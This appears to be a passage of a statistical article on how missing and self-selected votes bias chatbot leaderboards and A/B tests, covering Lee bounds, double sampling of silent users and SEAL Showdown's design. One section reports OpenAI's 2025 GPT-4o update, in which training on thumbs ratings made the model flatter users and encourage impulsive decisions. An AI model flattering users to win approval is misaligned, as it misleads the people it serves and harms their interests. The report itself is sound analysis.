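| UltraFeedback | 0.146 | 0.475 | 0.521 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.554 | 0.754 | 0.787 |

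Most of the improvement comes from no longer treating silence as disapproval, and several older methods also avoid this mistake. On two of the three datasets, one of those methods had a smaller average error than ImplicitRM.

Wang and colleagues simulated users copying answers by taking known ratings and hiding some of the positive ones at random. Every good answer therefore had the same chance of producing a signal, regardless of its type. In real use that chance varies, and the researchers note that people copy factual answers much more often than conversational replies. The test shows that the method can handle missing signals, but not that it can handle signals that are missing more often for some types of answer.

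Copy rates can make equally satisfying models look different when people ask them different kinds of questions. Suppose two models each satisfy 80% of their users, and satisfied users copy half of all factual answers but only 5% of conversational ones. If half of the first model's answers are factual and the rest conversational, users copy 22% of its answers. If only a fifth of the second model's answers are factual, users copy 11%. The first model appears twice as useful, although the only difference is what people asked.

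### Randomised tests with unequal response rates

Companies often test a new model by randomly assigning some users to it. As in an arena, random assignment makes the two groups of users similar, but those who respond in each group may still differ.

Suppose a company gives model A to 100,000 users and model B to another 100,000. 4,000 people rate A and 5,000 rate B. Thumbs-up make up 55% of A's ratings and 60% of B's. B's higher share may not mean it is better, because the 1,000 additional raters might be people who would not have rated A.

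The economist David Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, devised a way to limit the damage from such differences. It assumes that the model with the higher response rate only adds raters, so everyone who would rate A would also rate B. The share of B's ratings that come from added raters is then

(5% − 4%) / 5% = 20%

The analyst cannot tell which 1,000 ratings came from the added raters, so the analyst removes the most favourable 1,000 and then, separately, the least favourable 1,000. If the added raters all pressed thumbs-up, the other 4,000 ratings include 2,000 thumbs-up, or 50%. If they all pressed thumbs-down, the other 4,000 include 3,000, or 75%. Among people who would rate either model, B's thumbs-up rate is therefore between 5 percentage points below A's and 20 points above it, so the test does not show which model those people prefer.

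The range narrows quickly as the response rates get closer. If 4,900 people had rated A, the analyst would remove only 100 of B's ratings. B's share would then lie between 59.2% and 61.2%, 4 to 6 points ahead of A. Sampling error adds about 2 points on each side, so B would still be ahead.

These *Lee bounds* are much tighter than worst-case bounds, which would put the share of users whom model A satisfies between 2% and 98%. Lee developed the method for a trial of Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people, where researchers could see wages only for people with jobs. Four years after the trial began, the worst-case bounds on the programme's effect on wages ran from −75% to +80%. Lee's method ruled out effects below −3.7% and above 11.2%.

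The bounds are tight partly because they cover only people who would leave a rating whichever model they got. In the example, these people make up 4% of users, and the other 96% could have quite different preferences.

The assumption that one model only adds raters is also doubtful for thumbs ratings. A user who gets a wrong answer from A may press thumbs-down, but would not have rated an adequate answer from B. Another user might press thumbs-up when delighted by B's answer, but not bother to rate A's. Each model then attracts raters whom the other would not. In the extreme case, nobody among the 4,000 people who rated A or the 5,000 who rated B would have rated the other model. Lee explains that without this assumption, the bounds are informative only if the two response rates add up to more than 100%, and here they add up to 9%.

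In *Better Lee Bounds*, Semenova (2020) found that the assumption failed even in the Job Corps trial. Semenova's version lets the direction vary between groups with different characteristics. A company could use it if, for example, a new model drew more ratings from programmers and fewer from students, but not if individual programmers reacted in opposite ways.

A company can partly check the assumption when two models have equal response rates. If neither model adds raters, the people who rated A and the people who rated B should have had similar characteristics before the test, such as how often they left ratings. A clear difference shows that the assumption is wrong. The company could still miss a violation, because the two groups could differ in ways it didn't record.

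### Thumbs ratings in training

Companies also train models on ratings, so a bias in the ratings can change how a model behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

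The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI did not measure the ratings' separate effect. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations also made the flattery worse.

Tests before the release did not catch the problem. OpenAI had given the new model to a small number of users and compared measures such as thumbs ratings and usage, which suggested that people liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

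Nothing in this account shows that silent users disagreed with those who left ratings. Many people may enjoy flattery, in which case the new model would have scored well even if everyone had responded. Correcting for missing ratings would then not have revealed the problem, because the ratings measured how much people liked an answer at the time, not whether it was good for them.

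## Collecting votes so that less correction is needed

An operator can't make everyone vote, but can choose when users decide whether to take part and what they know when they decide. Users who leave after reading two answers may be withholding an opinion of them, which isn't possible for users who decline before seeing the answers. The table compares six designs, which an operator can combine.

| Design | Selection it removes | Selection or bias that remains | Main cost |
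|---|---|---|---|
| Optional vote after the answers | None | Users may stay silent because of what they read | Free model access |
| Choice to skip before the answers appear | Skipping because of the new answers | Busy users skip more, and anyone can still leave after reading | Fewer battles |
| Randomly timed request during normal use | Visiting in order to compare models | Users choose the product and often the model | A working chat product and many prompts per battle |
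| Paid panel | Most silence after reading | People choose to join, and write prompts for a study | Payment for every verdict |
| Random follow-up of silent users | Silence, if everyone answers | Refusals, and verdicts that change with delay or payment | High cost per verdict, but few verdicts |
| Forced preference plus a question on acceptability | Missing ties, if users stay | Arbitrary choices between equal answers | An extra click |

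Optional voting is the cheapest design and gives the least protection against selective voting. Compar:IA uses it and offers visitors no payment, badges or personal rankings. Termignon and colleagues take the lack of incentives as a sign that the votes reflect spontaneous engagement, but also warn that self-selection affects the leaderboard. A paid panel such as HUMAINE's avoids most missing votes, because participants must finish each comparison to be paid.

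### Separating preference from acceptability

The usual four voting buttons combine the questions of which answer is better and whether either is good enough. An operator can separate them by first requiring the user to choose the left or right answer, then asking whether each one is acceptable. A user who sees two useless answers can then report that and still say which was less bad.

In the earlier example, 30 of 100 users saw a tie. If those users had to choose and split evenly, model A's lead would stay at 35 rating points, but if they left without voting, it would grow to 50. Forcing a choice therefore solves the problem of missing ties only if users with no preference stay and vote.

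Some of those users will probably click whichever answer is more convenient, since voters in Arena's unrequested battles leaned towards the left-hand answer. Placing the answers at random stops this from favouring one model on average. The site should also save the first choice before it asks the second question, so that the vote still counts if the user leaves between the two. It could ask the second question to a random tenth of voters. With 4,200 votes, that gives 420 replies, enough to measure a 17% rate of unacceptable pairs to within about four percentage points.

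### How SEAL Showdown collects votes

Scale AI, a data-labelling company, launched a leaderboard called SEAL Showdown in September 2025 that requests votes during normal use and lets users skip early. The voters are contributors to Outlier, Scale's platform for data work. They use a chat app called Playground for everyday tasks and can skip any comparison or opt out of them all, according to Gu (2025) in *Introducing SEAL Showdown*. Gu told Bloomberg Law (2025), in *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*, that voting is unpaid and that contributors see free access to expensive models as a perk.

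Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes the procedure. A user picks a model and chats with it. Occasionally, the app offers a comparison, which the user can skip before any answer appears. If the user accepts, one answer comes from the model already in use, which Scale calls the *in-flow* model, and the other from an opponent that Scale selects. The app hides both names and displays the answers as the models write them. The user then chooses left, right, "both good" or "both bad", and the ranking counts the last two as ties. The app reveals the names, continues the conversation from the winning answer and suggests switching to the winner.

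Scale does not want popular models to take up most of the battles, so it favours pairs about which it knows little. The chance of drawing a pair is proportional to

√(variance / n) − √(variance / (n + 1))

where n is the number of times Scale has already selected the pair and the variance is that of its win rate. The difference measures how much one more battle would reduce the standard error. If two pairs have the same variance, one with 100 battles is about eight times as likely to be drawn as one with 400. Scale then has to find a user who is already talking to one of the two models, so the actual mix of battles departs from these probabilities. In practice, GPT-4.1 dominated ordinary use of the app, but battles were spread more evenly across models.

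### Selection that remains in SEAL Showdown

Scale AI reports that people with fewer than 20 battles supplied 95.3% of all battles on Showdown, and that about 60% of participants had three or fewer. On Chatbot Arena, by contrast, the most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes on unchanged models. Showdown users can't request one battle after another, which probably explains part of the difference.

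The voters are still an unusual group. Their median age is 31, and only 7.4% are 55 or over. Scale says that 88.6% have a college degree, but the definitions in the report's appendix also count people still studying for one. Only 5.1% have a high school education or less. If that group made up 40% of the target population, each of its votes would need a weight of about eight. Scale verifies users' ages and education, so it could apply such weights, but they would not correct for any experience the voters have in judging AI answers.

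The early skip also protects less against selective voting than it would on a site that draws both models at random. Users decide before seeing the new answers, but they have already read earlier ones from the in-flow model. Suppose half of model i's users are satisfied and would prefer its next answer 60% of the time, while the other half are dissatisfied and would prefer it 40% of the time. If satisfied users accept 30% of comparisons and dissatisfied users accept 60%, model i wins 46.7% of the votes instead of 50%, and its rating is 23 points too low.

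Users also choose the in-flow model, which weakens random assignment. Suppose users of either model vote for their own model 55% of the time, and 80% of the battles between the two come from users of model i. Model i then wins 53% of the votes and appears 21 points ahead, even though the two are equally good. Scale adds a term to its Bradley–Terry model for the average advantage of the in-flow model, which removes this error. A single term can't fully correct the scores if some models have more loyal users than others.

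The effect of early skipping depends on how often people skip. Neither the technical report nor Scale Labs' *SEAL Showdown Methodology* gives the number of comparisons offered or the share that users declined.

### GPT-5 in a different setting

Scale AI later tested whether asking for votes in the middle of ordinary chats explained GPT-5's surprisingly low ranking. *SEAL Showdown: Insights from GPT-5*, published on 20 November 2025, reported that GPT-5, a reasoning model, ranked 19th of 22 entries at its default setting after adjustment for style. GPT-5 Chat, the version without extended reasoning, tied for first. GPT-5 did worse when it reasoned for longer, ranking 14th at the low reasoning setting and 21st at the high one.

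For the test, Scale asked annotators to write prompts specifically to compare GPT-5 with other models. GPT-5 lost most of its battles against 11 of 12 opponents. Its win rate ranged from 25% against Gemini 2.5 Flash to 53% against o4-mini, and averaged about 35%. The post lists 846 battles in total, but the counts for each opponent add up to 918. With 55 to 84 battles per opponent, nine of the losses are too large to be chance, but the other three results could be.

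Scale did not calculate a new rank from these battles, so the test does not show how many places GPT-5 would have moved. It does suggest that the chat setting alone is unlikely to have caused the low position. The test can't separate the effects of early skipping, the choice of in-flow model and the kinds of prompt, because all three may have changed together. People also judged chat answers in both settings, whereas OpenAI had optimised this version of GPT-5 for coding and for agents that carry out tasks.

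### Voice Showdown

Scale extended the design to spoken conversations in March 2026. *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu et al., 2026) reports that comparisons appear on fewer than 5% of voice prompts, which keeps interruptions rare. At that rate, 10,000 battles require more than 200,000 prompts, even if nobody skips.

A user can recognise a spoken model by its voice, so the app gives the in-flow model a new voice for the comparison and pairs it with an opponent whose voice has the same gender. It also starts both answers at the same time, so that neither model gains from replying faster. The estimated advantage of the in-flow model was close to zero. This suggests that users had no general loyalty to the model they were using, but the average could be close to zero even if some models had an advantage and others a disadvantage.

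When both answers are spoken, users must listen to at least three seconds of each before voting. RSI Arena instead discarded votes cast too quickly for the user to have read both answers. Setting a minimum time in advance gives hasty users a chance to comply, but some may leave, so the site should log those departures.

Scale never offers comparisons on prompts shorter than five seconds or on fillers such as "okay". This avoids pointless comparisons but also removes some difficult ones. Misheard speech was the leading cause of failure on prompts under ten seconds, at 38%, and some models often answered short prompts in the wrong language. Leaving out the shortest prompts may therefore help models that mishear people. An operator could test this by offering comparisons on a small random share of those prompts.

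### Following up a random sample of silent users

With all the designs so far, some users still don't vote. The most direct way to learn what they think is to choose some of them at random and make a much greater effort to get their verdicts. Hansen and Hurwitz (1946, reprinted 2004) proposed this method, called *double sampling*, for postal surveys in *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys*. They sent cheap questionnaires to everyone in the sample, then sent interviewers to a random subset of those who had not replied.

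In the running example, 4,200 of 10,000 users vote, and 2,200 of them (52.4%) prefer model i. The site selects 290 of the 5,800 silent users at random and persuades all of them to answer. Suppose 140 of these, or 48.3%, prefer model i. Each answer stands for 20 silent users, so the estimate for everyone is

0.42 × 52.4% + 0.58 × 48.3% = 50%

The models are tied, and the 17-point lead in the recorded votes was false. The calculation does not assume that users who don't vote resemble those who do. Unlike extrapolation from a randomly varied request to vote, it also does not assume that a trend among voters continues.

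The standard error of model i's share is

√[0.25 / 10,000 + 0.58 × (20 − 1) × 0.25 / 10,000]

The first term is the error that would remain if all 10,000 users answered, and the second comes from asking only one in 20 of the silent users. The standard error is 1.7 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 3.4 percentage points, or 24 rating points. The original votes had a smaller margin, about 10 rating points, but it was centered on the wrong value.

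More follow-ups improve precision faster than more battles do. If a battle costs 2 cents and persuading a silent user to answer costs $2, the example costs $780. For the same money, the operator could run about 3,900 battles and 350 follow-ups, which would reduce the margin from 3.4 to 3.2 percentage points. Hansen and Hurwitz worked out how to find the cheapest combination for a required precision.

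A leaderboard operator can spread 290 follow-ups per model across its opponents and fit one weighted ranking, instead of collecting 290 for every pair. For twenty models, this takes 2,900 answers, because each answer concerns two models, whereas covering all 190 pairs separately would take 55,100. With 10,000 battles per model as well, the margin of error on the gap between two closely matched models would be about 33 rating points. That is too wide to order neighbours three points apart, but narrow enough to reveal large errors caused by users not voting.

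Many arenas can't contact users after they leave. Compar:IA, for example, requires no account and keeps only short-term session identifiers. Such an arena could select a random 5% of battles in advance and try harder to get a vote in those battles if the user starts to leave or asks a new question without voting. *Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022), a paper on medical records, confirms that it is valid to choose the follow-up group at random before the study. Every kind of user who doesn't vote must have some chance of selection, so the site would also need a way to reach people who close the page immediately.

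### When silent users refuse again

The calculation for 290 users assumes that all of them answer, which rarely happens in real follow-ups. *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey* (Smith, 2006) describes two American surveys in which only 40% of the people selected for follow-up responded, even though interviewers had focused on them. In one, the National Survey of Family Growth, the first round reached 64% of people, and the follow-up raised the weighted response rate to 78–79%. In the arena example, the same follow-up success rate would raise the weighted response rate from 42% to about 65%.

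The table shows how refusals affect the worst-case bounds. In each row with follow-up answers, 48.3% of those who answer prefer model i. The ranges leave out sampling error, which would widen them.

| Follow-up answers out of 290 | Users whose verdict remains unknown | Model i's possible share | Model i's possible lead (rating points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290 | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| 261 | 5.8% | 47.2% to 53.0% | −20 to 21 |
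| 145 | 29.0% | 36.0% to 65.0% | −100 to 107 |
| 116 | 34.8% | 33.2% to 68.0% | −121 to 131 |
| No follow-up | 58.0% | 22.0% to 80.0% | −220 to 241 |

Even one refusal in ten adds as much uncertainty as the false lead that the follow-up was meant to test. Assuming that people who refuse have the same preferences as those who answer would bring back the assumption about silent users that the follow-up was meant to avoid. A follow-up with many refusals can still be useful. *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* reports an experiment in which 536 of 1,980 people skipped a second survey. The researchers offered a random 100 of them $4 instead of the original $1, and 72 answered. This follow-up narrowed the range of possible effects from 3.25 points to 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 6.

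Paying people to leave reviews does not necessarily bring in the least satisfied. *More Reviews May Not Help* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2021) analysed an experiment on about 650,000 Airbnb listings that had no reviews. Guests who had not reviewed their stay after eight or nine days received either a plain reminder or the offer of a $25 coupon. The coupon raised the share who left a review from 24% to 37% and lowered the average rating from 4.48 to 4.41 stars. If the coupon did not change the ratings of guests who would have reviewed anyway, the additional reviews averaged about 4.3 stars. But almost two thirds of the guests offered a coupon still left no review, and stays that led to a complaint were less likely to be reviewed. The coupon mainly added reviews of mediocre stays, while many bad stays remained unreviewed.

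Double sampling also requires that users give the same verdict in the follow-up as they would have given at first. *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds* calls this *outcome stability* and warns that payment, delay or a different way of asking can break it. A programmer may prefer one answer on Monday, then run the code and change their mind before the follow-up email arrives on Tuesday. The later verdict may be better informed, but the operator can't combine it with Monday's votes as if they measured the same thing.

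People who ignored the original request will probably ignore a follow-up that repeats it. *Double sampling for informatively missing data* therefore considers the method easiest to justify when the second attempt collects data differently, such as by telephoning patients whose records are incomplete. But a different method is also more likely to change the answers. A reasonable compromise for an arena is to ask the same question about the same two answers within minutes, and change only how hard the site tries to get a reply. *Survey estimation under informative nonresponse with follow up* suggests a short question for such a follow-up. To check whether verdicts are stable, an operator can send the follow-up to a random group of people who did vote and count how many give a different verdict.

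An arena operator could show every silent user a small reminder and offer payment to a random few of them. *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys* (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024) describes a similar approach in two rounds of the Canadian Social Survey. Statistics Canada telephoned a random 75% of non-respondents in one round and 50% in the other, while the rest continued to receive letters, emails and texts. In simulations with 20,000 people, telephoning fewer non-respondents did not noticeably increase the bias, as long as the weights let late respondents who were called represent similar people who were not. Some bias remained because some people refused even after being called.

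### A minimum public record

Readers can't judge any of these designs from the scores alone. Any arena could also publish five items that would let readers judge how much missing votes could matter, without releasing a prompt or an individual vote. The table shows what these items could look like for the two-model example.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Battles shown | 10,000 shown, 4,200 with a vote |
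| Vote rate by model | Model i 42%, model j 42% |
| Filters applied | Before this count, removed 500 battles from automated traffic, 3 of them with a vote |
| Target population | Adults who use chatbots at work, with votes weighted by topic |
| Tipping point for each close pair | Model i leads by 17 points, and the lead disappears if 48.3% of silent users prefer i (response ratio 1.10) |

A site with an early skip button should separately list the comparisons it offered, those that users skipped and those it showed. Compar:IA comes close to listing the comparisons it offered. According to *What Wins a Vote?*, Compar:IA's July 2026 release has 641,277 rows, one for each turn of a conversation, and about 208,000 reactions. The release includes turns without a vote, so anyone can count the conversations that ended without one, except those that Compar:IA had already removed.

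Scale does not share the votes behind its ranking with outsiders, partly so that developers can't train their models to suit it. This is reasonable, but it also prevents outsiders from checking for selective voting. Publishing counts of comparisons offered, skipped and completed for each model would not create the same risk, because developers can't train a model on totals.

The record of filters should state how many votes each rule removed for and against each model, and how the ranking treats ties. An arena that adjusts its scores should show the unadjusted ones too. *What Wins a Vote?* found that adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, and it recommends publishing both sets of scores.

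An arena should specify the period for which it defines its target population, because the people who vote can change quickly. Compar:IA had recorded about 300,000 unique visitors by February 2026. Termignon and colleagues expected more than 1.5 million students to use it during 2026 through PIX, a national programme that teaches digital skills. If many of them vote, the ranking could soon reflect the preferences of students doing coursework instead of those of curious volunteers. The arena should therefore report who voted in each period alongside the population it wants to describe.

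For tipping points, an arena could define a close pair as one whose order would change at a response ratio of 1.1 or less, or a gap of up to about 17 rating points. Among twenty models spaced three points apart, 85 of the 190 pairs qualify. The operator can automatically calculate all 85 tipping points from the scores and vote rates, along with the lower thresholds that allow for sampling error.
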